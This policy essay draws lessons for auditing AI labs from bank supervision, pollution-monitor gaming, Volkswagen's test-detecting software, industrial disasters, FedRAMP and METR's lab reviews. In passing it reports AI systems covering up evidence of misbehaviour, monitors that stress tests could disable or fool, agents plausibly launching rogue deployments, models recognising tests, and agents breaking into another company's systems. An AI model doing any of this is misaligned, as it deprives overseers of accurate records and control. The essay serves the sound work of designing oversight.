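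Depositors were also unusually likely to run. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, as Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors then withdrew $40 billion, and another $100 billion was about to follow, according to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Together that is about four-fifths of the deposits SVB held at the end of 2022. When regulators closed the bank on 10 March, the figures in its latest Call Report were 69 days old.

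None of the automatic triggers worked at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Its official capital ratios put it in the top category on the day it closed, so prompt corrective action never began. The liquidity coverage ratio didn't apply because regulators had exempted banks of SVB's size and type in 2019. The Federal Reserve later estimated that SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets the full ratio required in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. Full compliance would have given SVB more cash, but not enough to cover $140 billion of withdrawals.

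#### What supervisors knew

SVB's supervisors had noticed many of its problems. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* notes that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, yet supervisors had rated its liquidity as strong. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a March 2019 letter in which supervisors told the bank that it still needed "significant efforts" to bring its risk management into line with guidance, and mentioned weaknesses in how it managed liquidity and interest rates. Supervisors nevertheless rated its management satisfactory in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

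The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog found that supervisors did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022 (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). According to Federal Reserve records, they planned in January 2023 to lower its rating for sensitivity to interest rates, but the bank failed first.

SVB failed its internal tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding (Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank changed the assumptions behind its risk measures to make the risks look smaller, instead of reducing them. For example, it assumed that depositors would keep their money there for longer, which made its exposure to interest rates look better. An AI lab could similarly assume a higher catch rate for its monitor after the monitor misses several planted flaws.

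#### Two explanations for the delay

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks after SVB failed. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully recognized how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Finally, it blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed a 2018 law.

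A second review disputes the last point. The Federal Reserve hired a consulting firm, Starling, to conduct it because the first review was internal and had an "expedited timeframe and limited scope", according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented the initial findings in September 2026. She reportedly said that staff "knew, or should have known" about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that the looser rules did not cause the delay. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and they weren't sure who had the authority to decide.

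There are good reasons to treat this second account carefully. It only reassesses three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, and the Federal Reserve did not release the full report. The account also clears Randal Quarles, the official who oversaw the loosening. Members of the Senate Banking Committee had already complained in June of a conflict of interest, because Quarles chaired a report that the same firm published in April.

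The two reviews agree that supervisors had much of the information they needed and acted too slowly. More frequent figures might have helped in the last week, but they wouldn't have helped with findings that had been open for years. The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to tell its supervision leaders every month about any matter where they were unsure whether to act. That rule addresses hesitation directly, but an examiner who is sure no action is needed won't report anything.

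#### Rewriting the ratings

Supervisors are changing CAMELS, partly because banks complained that examiners paid too much attention to policies and paperwork. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) about SVB similarly argued that supervision had come to resemble management consulting and should pay more attention to core financial risks. The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal would end the special weight given to the Management rating. Under it, examiners could generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk controls only if the weakness created "material financial risk".

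The proposal would also remove a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the factors behind the Management rating. SVB's 31 open findings were evidence on that factor. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that less scrutiny of management would keep supervisors from seeing future problems. The FFIEC acknowledged a small risk that the revised ratings would contain less information. But SVB doesn't clearly support either side, because its supervisors had written plenty about poor management without lowering the rating, and its most dangerous weakness was a financial risk visible in its returns.

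Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal left its new threshold, "material financial risk", legally ambiguous, according to Campbell (2026) in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*. The word "severe" in an AI safety framework has the same problem. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC finalised the revision, the first comprehensive one in 30 years, and recommended that its member agencies adopt it. *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will keep using the old version until the office adopts its own rule.

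### What AI labs could borrow

Common definitions would be the most valuable part of bank reporting to adopt for AI labs. A regulator could specify what counts as an agent run, when a run counts as monitored, and which runs a lab may leave out. If two labs then reported that 96% of their runs were monitored, the figures would mean the same thing, and neither lab could raise its figure by choosing which runs to count. The regulator would need to update the instructions every quarter, as happens with the Call Report, to cover new kinds of agent.

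A signature could then make someone responsible for the number. Suppose a lab's head of security had to sign a return stating that monitors read 96% of runs, as the regulator defines them, with a fine for each day a false figure went uncorrected. The head of security would have a strong reason to ask how the team had calculated it. A company could still find a loophole in the definitions, as Lehman's lawyers did, but it would have to look for one.

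Evidence from banking also supports measuring over a whole period. Munyan's comparison suggests that a lab reporting coverage on the last day of each quarter would be tempted to raise coverage just for that day. Reporting an average for the quarter would remove most of the temptation but would hide a single bad day, so labs should report the worst day as well.

Some labs have promised to embed outside evaluators, who would be roughly like a bank's resident examiners. Bank supervisors' ratings predicted failures that balance sheets alone did not, which suggests that embedded evaluators could add information missing from a lab's reported figures. But their access would be of limited use if they were afraid to act on what they found, as happened with examiners at SVB.

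Labs could also copy the test that exposed understated trading risk. A lab could state in advance how many planted flaws it expects its monitors to miss, then publish the actual number. If it predicted 20 misses in 100 and repeatedly got 35, outsiders would learn that its estimates were too optimistic.

### What does not carry over

Bank supervisors can add up risks because they measure most of them in money. A bad loan, a fall in bond prices and a fraud all reduce the same capital, so one ratio gives some indication of how large a loss a bank could survive. AI labs have no common unit like this, so nobody can say how much extra monitoring coverage would make up for a weakness in the security of model weights. A lab also can't hold a reserve that would absorb the theft of those weights.

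Regulators could still set a separate minimum for each figure, but they would have little experience to base it on. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014, so researchers could check which ratios and ratings had been useful warnings, but no AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks describe. A rule that coverage must stay above 95% would therefore be a reasonable guess, more like the assumed 40% outflow of deposits than a threshold derived from data.

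There are also more than 4,000 insured banks in the United States but only a dozen or so frontier labs. A bank analyst can compare a small rural lender with hundreds of similar banks and quickly see if its level of overdue loans is unusual. An analyst of labs might have only two or three similar labs to compare it with, all changing at the same time.

The speed of change may be the hardest difference between banks and AI labs to deal with. Banking regulators revised CAMELS in 1996 and again in 2026, while OpenAI's ratio of agent to human working time more than tripled in less than one quarterly reporting cycle. Daily figures would solve part of this problem, since software can collect them as fast as the work changes, but they would not help a regulator decide what a new figure means.

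### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

Several people want an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawfare reports that one of its contributors proposed the idea in April 2026, Google published its own version in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body on the same model.

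In an essay quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026), Hassabis wrote that AI testing needed to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Under his proposal, labs would at first voluntarily share new models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

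The plan won praise from people who seldom agree. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both calling it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

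Such a body could pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models. It could also change its tests without waiting for Congress, which matters because a test can become obsolete within months. Government supervision would give it more authority than a club of labs would have.

The proposal copies less of financial supervision than its name suggests. It includes a test in the 30 days before release, which resembles a bank examination, but no equivalent of the Call Report or the daily liquidity form. The body would learn little about what a lab's agents did inside the company in the months before the test, including during internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. To supervise that activity, it would need regular reports on internal use and the right to check them against the lab's logs.

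Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see problems with using FINRA as a template, including industry funding, classified findings and the immaturity of the science of evaluating AI. Industry funding would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than for FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and so can risk angering one of them. A body with six member labs might depend on each for a large part of its budget, its technical knowledge and its access to models. A levy fixed in law would make it harder for a lab to threaten the budget, but the body would still need the labs' expertise.

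If test results showing that a model can help attack a power grid are classified, the AI body may be unable to tell the public, or even some of its own staff, why it objected to the model's release. Bank supervisors also keep their ratings secret, but outsiders can still read a bank's Call Report and judge the bank for themselves. Without a similar public report from AI labs, outsiders would have to rely on another attestation, the AI body's statement that a lab had passed.

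In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before deployment, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. In the article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Bogen wants measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix whatever the testers find. That duty would give the body more power than a voluntary testing scheme, but someone would still have to enforce it. SVB's supervisors could already order the bank to fix its problems, but they spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement and still had not delivered it when the bank failed.

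## What happened when other industries measured automatically

Bank supervisors depend on figures that banks calculate themselves. Some other regulators take readings directly from instruments, which gives people fewer chances to adjust the numbers. Air pollution is the best case for studying the effect, because researchers can compare official readings with satellite measurements, which cover the same air and which nobody on the ground controls.

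### Automatic air monitors in China

Before automation, local environmental bureaus in China collected readings from air monitors and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials were promoted partly for meeting targets, including air pollution targets, so they had a motive to leave out the most polluted hours or report lower numbers. The public had reason to suspect the official readings, because the hourly readings that the US embassy in Beijing posted on Twitter from 2008 were typically higher.

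In 2012, the government began connecting the monitors to a system that sent readings to the capital in real time and published them every hour. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. It looked at PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) because the equipment for measuring it did not change. A jump in reported PM10 on the day of the switch would therefore suggest that reporting had changed, unless the air had suddenly become dirtier.

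Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after the switch to automatic monitoring. The average after the switch was about 100, so the old figures had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite readings showed no jump, and the higher reported levels lasted. The researchers analysed 74 cities separately and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

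The new system also set stricter rules on missing data. A monthly average now required readings from 27 days, up from 5. Under the old rule, a bureau could discard most of a month and still publish an average. A lab's monthly coverage figure would need a similar minimum, or the lab could leave out the week in which its monitor failed.

The manipulation continued after automation because city governments still ran the stations. Some cities sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an were caught stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. The instruments then sent correct readings of artificially clean air. In 2016, the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose by tender and paid directly.

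Cities responded by giving those firms other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that a city's chance of giving a contract in a given quarter to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Local officials also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station. The rise in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

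Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the improvement from outsourcing. Cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this evidence is weaker than the jump on the day monitoring was automated. But it's hard to think of an innocent reason why the air would improve only at the monitors after a city signed a contract.

### Air quality on unmonitored days

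The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six, which cost about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily measurement. It published the schedule in advance, so anyone could tell which days would go unmeasured. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on those days around 1,193 of these sites.

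Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal standard, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been good. If ground-level pollution followed the same pattern, readings at a site with a 7% gap would be about 5.5% below the true average, which could keep a county within the standard.

Three comparisons make coincidence an unlikely explanation. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site that measured every sixth day shut down. There was also no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal standard to meet. People gamed the schedule only where a bad reading had consequences, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

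Local governments seem to have played a part. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so factories or other polluters probably did more.

The gap was smaller at sites that measured more often. At those that measured one day in three, it was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them.

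Even continuous monitoring misses what happens while the instrument is off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether American air monitors tended to stop sampling when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. The researchers examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

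### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the incentives of pollution auditors without changing their instruments. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its licence. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, which was less than proper measurements cost, and some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

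Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants into a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
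- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

The table compares auditors' readings of particle emissions from boiler chimneys with the repeat readings. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Reading | Auditors | Repeat visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system | Just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
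| Reformed system | Just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors had been inventing readings that narrowly passed. The reform made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% figure shows.

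The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These reductions probably depended on the regulator acting on bad reports. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another because, for example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor on the side.

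Illinois has adopted part of this package for AI labs by banning audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor there can still hope the lab will rehire it.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests on instruments that worked correctly. The cars' software detected tests from signals such as speed, engine running time and steering wheel position, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. The laboratory results therefore did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

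Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

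Regulators responded by making tests less predictable and more like ordinary driving. The EPA told carmakers it might test under any conditions a driver could reasonably meet, and would not describe those conditions in advance. From 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

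Regulators could at least search the cars' software for the instructions that detected a test, but they can't do this with an AI model that has learned to recognise tests.

### Good indicators before a disaster

A figure can be honestly reported, accurate and hard to game, yet not track the hazard that matters. The nuclear power and oil refining industries both learned this from plants with good records.

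#### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced performance indicators for nuclear power plants. Each plant reports figures every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns and how often safety equipment is unavailable. The NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red. For example, up to three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation count as green. A plant with all its indicators green receives only the basic programme of inspections unless inspectors find something significant.

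The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had green indicators in March 2002, when workers repairing its reactor found a cavity about the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the water there, which was at over 2,000 pounds per square inch.

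The NRC's indicator for coolant leaks compared leaks from identified sources with a legal limit, but this leak was small and nobody had traced it. No indicator tracked the condition of the metal, but there was other evidence. Rust had clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors so badly that staff were changing them as often as every other day, and a photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

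Relying more on written statements would not have helped. When the NRC asked plants about cracked nozzles in 2001, FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, gave inaccurate information about its past inspections. The NRC later fined the company $5.45 million. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC's own inspections had also given the agency an incomplete picture of the plant.

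The NRC kept its coloured indicators and added checks for problems they had missed. In 2003 it ordered plants of this type to inspect their reactor lids directly and regularly. In 2006 it gave its inspectors more ways to assess safety culture, including whether staff follow up on warning signs like the clogged filters.

#### The explosion at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had its lowest injury rate on record in 2004, about a third of the average for American refineries. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

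Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains, which are common enough to produce a useful trend. A company can reduce them with protective equipment and careful habits. Preventing explosions depends on other things, such as working alarms, well-maintained equipment, and operators with enough rest and training. These are part of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. In 2007, a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for evidence that its process safety was acceptable.

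An automatic reading also misled the operators that day, as they filled a tower with flammable liquid during a restart. The level instrument could measure only the bottom few feet of the tower. As the tower filled, it showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, while the real level reached about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Instruments need independent tests near the limits of what they can measure, where a lab is also likely to have the least experience with its monitor.

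The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that the petroleum industry develop indicators for process safety. In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The first tier counts larger leaks of dangerous material, and the second counts smaller ones. The third counts challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief valve opening, and the fourth tracks routine safety work, such as whether inspections are overdue. Companies publish the first two tiers and mostly keep the others internal, so outsiders see more about past leaks than about warning signs of future ones.

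Companies still treated low injury rates as a sign of safety. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and the rig owner Transocean were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The rig exploded that evening and 11 people died. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it treated a fall in minor misbehaviour, such as agents editing the wrong file, as evidence that a model wouldn't try to steal its own weights.

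### Machine-checked evidence in cloud security

Cloud companies store data and run software for customers who can't inspect the servers, so many customers rely on a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and security controls, and hires an accounting firm to give an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months. For instance, the auditor might test a rule that departing staff lose their access by checking a sample of people who left.

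A SOC 2 report is therefore better evidence than the company's word alone. But the company largely chooses its own controls, and the report describes a period that ended before the customer reads it.

American federal agencies use a programme called FedRAMP to vet cloud services. Its older route, Rev5, relies heavily on written descriptions and yearly assessments. In 2024, reviewers complained that Microsoft had not provided proper, detailed security documentation for one of its largest cloud products and said they could not vouch for the product's security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved it anyway. The reviewers had noticed that evidence was missing, so the failure was in the decision to approve the product.

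#### How FedRAMP 20x works

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new route, called 20x, built around "key security indicators". Each is a result that the company must show, with an automatic check if possible. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires companies to change their systems by redeploying a recorded version, "wherever reasonable", instead of editing them directly. Software can check this by comparing the running system with the recorded version. Another indicator requires companies to keep reviewing whether their procedures for making changes are effective, which is much harder for software to judge.

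In the second pilot, automatic checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In the pilot rules, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required checks at least once every 7 days for indicators about machines and every 3 months for the rest. Weekly checks are a large improvement on yearly ones, but a fault could still last almost a week before a check found it, which is longer than the three days OpenAI's agents took to break into Hugging Face's systems.

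Companies design many of the checks themselves, so two companies can satisfy the same indicator in different ways. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes submissions ranging from extremely good to "terribly confusing". After the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported that the outside assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. Reviews went faster when the company had defined what would count as a failure and an assessor had read the code behind the checks. Both practices would suit AI labs, because a check that can never report a failure provides no more evidence than a written promise.

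#### Where the programme stands

The first pilot drew 26 complete submissions, and FedRAMP reviewed 13 of them before the phase ended in September 2025. None of the companies wanted to reuse existing assessments such as SOC 2. The second pilot, restricted mainly to earlier participants and priority services such as AI, drew 14 qualifying submissions. In June 2026, FedRAMP opened 20x beyond the pilots. Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone, including companies with older certificates, on 1 January 2027, and the last day for new Rev5 applications is 11 June 2027.

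The AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full 20x certificate at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). By 3 November there were also seven certificates at Class A, the entry level, and nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certificate from the pilot. Nobody has a certificate yet at Class D, the highest level, which FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot late in the year.

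There is little evidence so far about whether 20x makes services safer. FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the approach improved security, but it runs the programme and gave no figures on breaches. It also says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this. The pilots show that companies can produce machine-checked evidence within months and that assessors can review it.

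Some leading AI labs already give the government this kind of evidence or are preparing to. But the evidence covers the cloud services that agencies buy, not the agents that labs run on their own research.

These industries' experience supports asking labs for automatic readings, which make it harder to misreport whatever they measure but aren't grounds for conclusions about anything they leave out. A lab's coverage feed could be as accurate as the green indicators at Davis-Besse and still give no warning of a model that its monitors fail to understand. Researchers usually discovered the gaps by measuring the same thing another way, with a satellite, a repeat visit or equipment in the back of a car. Labs' figures will also need a second measurement, by someone who doesn't depend on the first.

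## Who checks the numbers

Researchers could check China's air monitors against satellite data, but outsiders have no comparable source of data on what an AI lab's agents do. In June 2026 Anthropic published a set of figures about its research, including a 76% success rate for Claude on the hardest and least specified coding tasks. Tom's Hardware noted that all the figures were "self-reported and unaudited". A live feed of metrics would have the same weakness unless someone independent could trace its figures to the raw records.

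### From an event to a published figure

A coverage figure starts with a log of an agent's actions, recorded by software. A query, which is a short program that searches the log, counts the relevant entries. A calculation turns the counts into a percentage, which somebody then describes in a report. An error at any step can make the published figure wrong, and different steps need different checks.

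| Step | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Event to log | The log misses the event | Compare the log with a second record, and plant test events |
| Storage | Someone alters or deletes entries | Tamper-evident log |
| Log to count | The query skips some runs | Read-only access to the logs and the query, and staff interviews |
| Count to figure | The calculation is wrong | Recalculate from a random sample |
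| Figure to report | The wording misdescribes the figure | Compare the report with internal documents |

An auditor cannot find an event in a log that never recorded it, so the auditor needs a second record to compare with the log. For example, the machines that run the agents separately record computing use. If those records show 1,000 hours of agent activity on a day when the log covers only 900, a tenth of the activity is missing from the log.

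A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed an entry after the software wrote it. The software gives each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

A hash function turns any data into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes completely if the data change at all. Each evening the lab sends the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider. If someone later deletes Wednesday's unmonitored runs, the log's fingerprint for Wednesday will no longer match the outsider's copy. This protects the log only after the software has written it. AI agents may also interfere with logs. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged labs to treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical.

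With read-only access, an auditor can search the logs and read the lab's query to see which runs the query leaves out. Interviews can help fill gaps in the records. For example, an engineer may know that one team runs its agents on separate machines that the logs don't cover.

An auditor can recalculate a figure from a small sample. Suppose a lab reports that it monitors 99.9% of its agents' runs when it actually monitors 97%. In 300 runs drawn at random, the auditor should expect about nine unmonitored runs if the true figure is 97%, and usually none if it is 99.9%. An auditor who challenges the figure after finding three or more would catch the false claim about 99% of the time, and would wrongly challenge an honest lab about 0.4% of the time. But the sample has to come from a full list of the agents' runs, because the monitor's own log contains only monitored runs.

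An auditor can also test most of the chain at once. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs a day and monitors read 96,000 of them. With the permission of a few senior people, the auditor starts 1,000 harmless extra runs that the monitors can't read. The day's published coverage should fall from 96% to about 95%. If it stays at 96%, some step is dropping unmonitored runs.

The last step, checking the report against the figures, needs no special technology, only someone who can see both. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It agreed with Anthropic's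 conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

### METR's pilot with four labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the widest check of this kind so far. Four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each let METR use the strongest models it had in-house and read their raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four.

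METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. *Progress Report March* (METR, 2026) reports that the labs' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that stress tests showed some could be disabled or fooled.

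The companies had no approval rights over the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave silently until it had approved the release of its confidential information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then dropped out after an unfavourable private report.

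Companies could also redact or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is understandable, but outsiders need those comparisons to tell which lab monitors its agents best.

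Other METR work in 2026 gave the lab even more control. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed a lab's claim can't tell whether METR saw raw records or just the lab's own account.

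### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

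METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure, but other analyses of the same data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

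The published data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR was somewhat more confident because it had seen more evidence. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

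Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued six weeks earlier for a higher standard. Cotra wrote that outside scientists would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. This would also let them judge the evaluators, making it harder for a lab to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Cotra accepted that labs would need some redactions, but this assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard on its central question.

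The dispute over what caused the acceleration shows how much the missing evidence matters. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, reasoning that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would also have given them more computing power for experiments. One version of the argument uses this model:

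software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Under this model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing that researchers use to test ideas. An auditor with Anthropic's computing records could at least establish how much computing for that purpose had grown.

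#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also showed that readers can learn little from a true statement. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

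*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version revealed more. That version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

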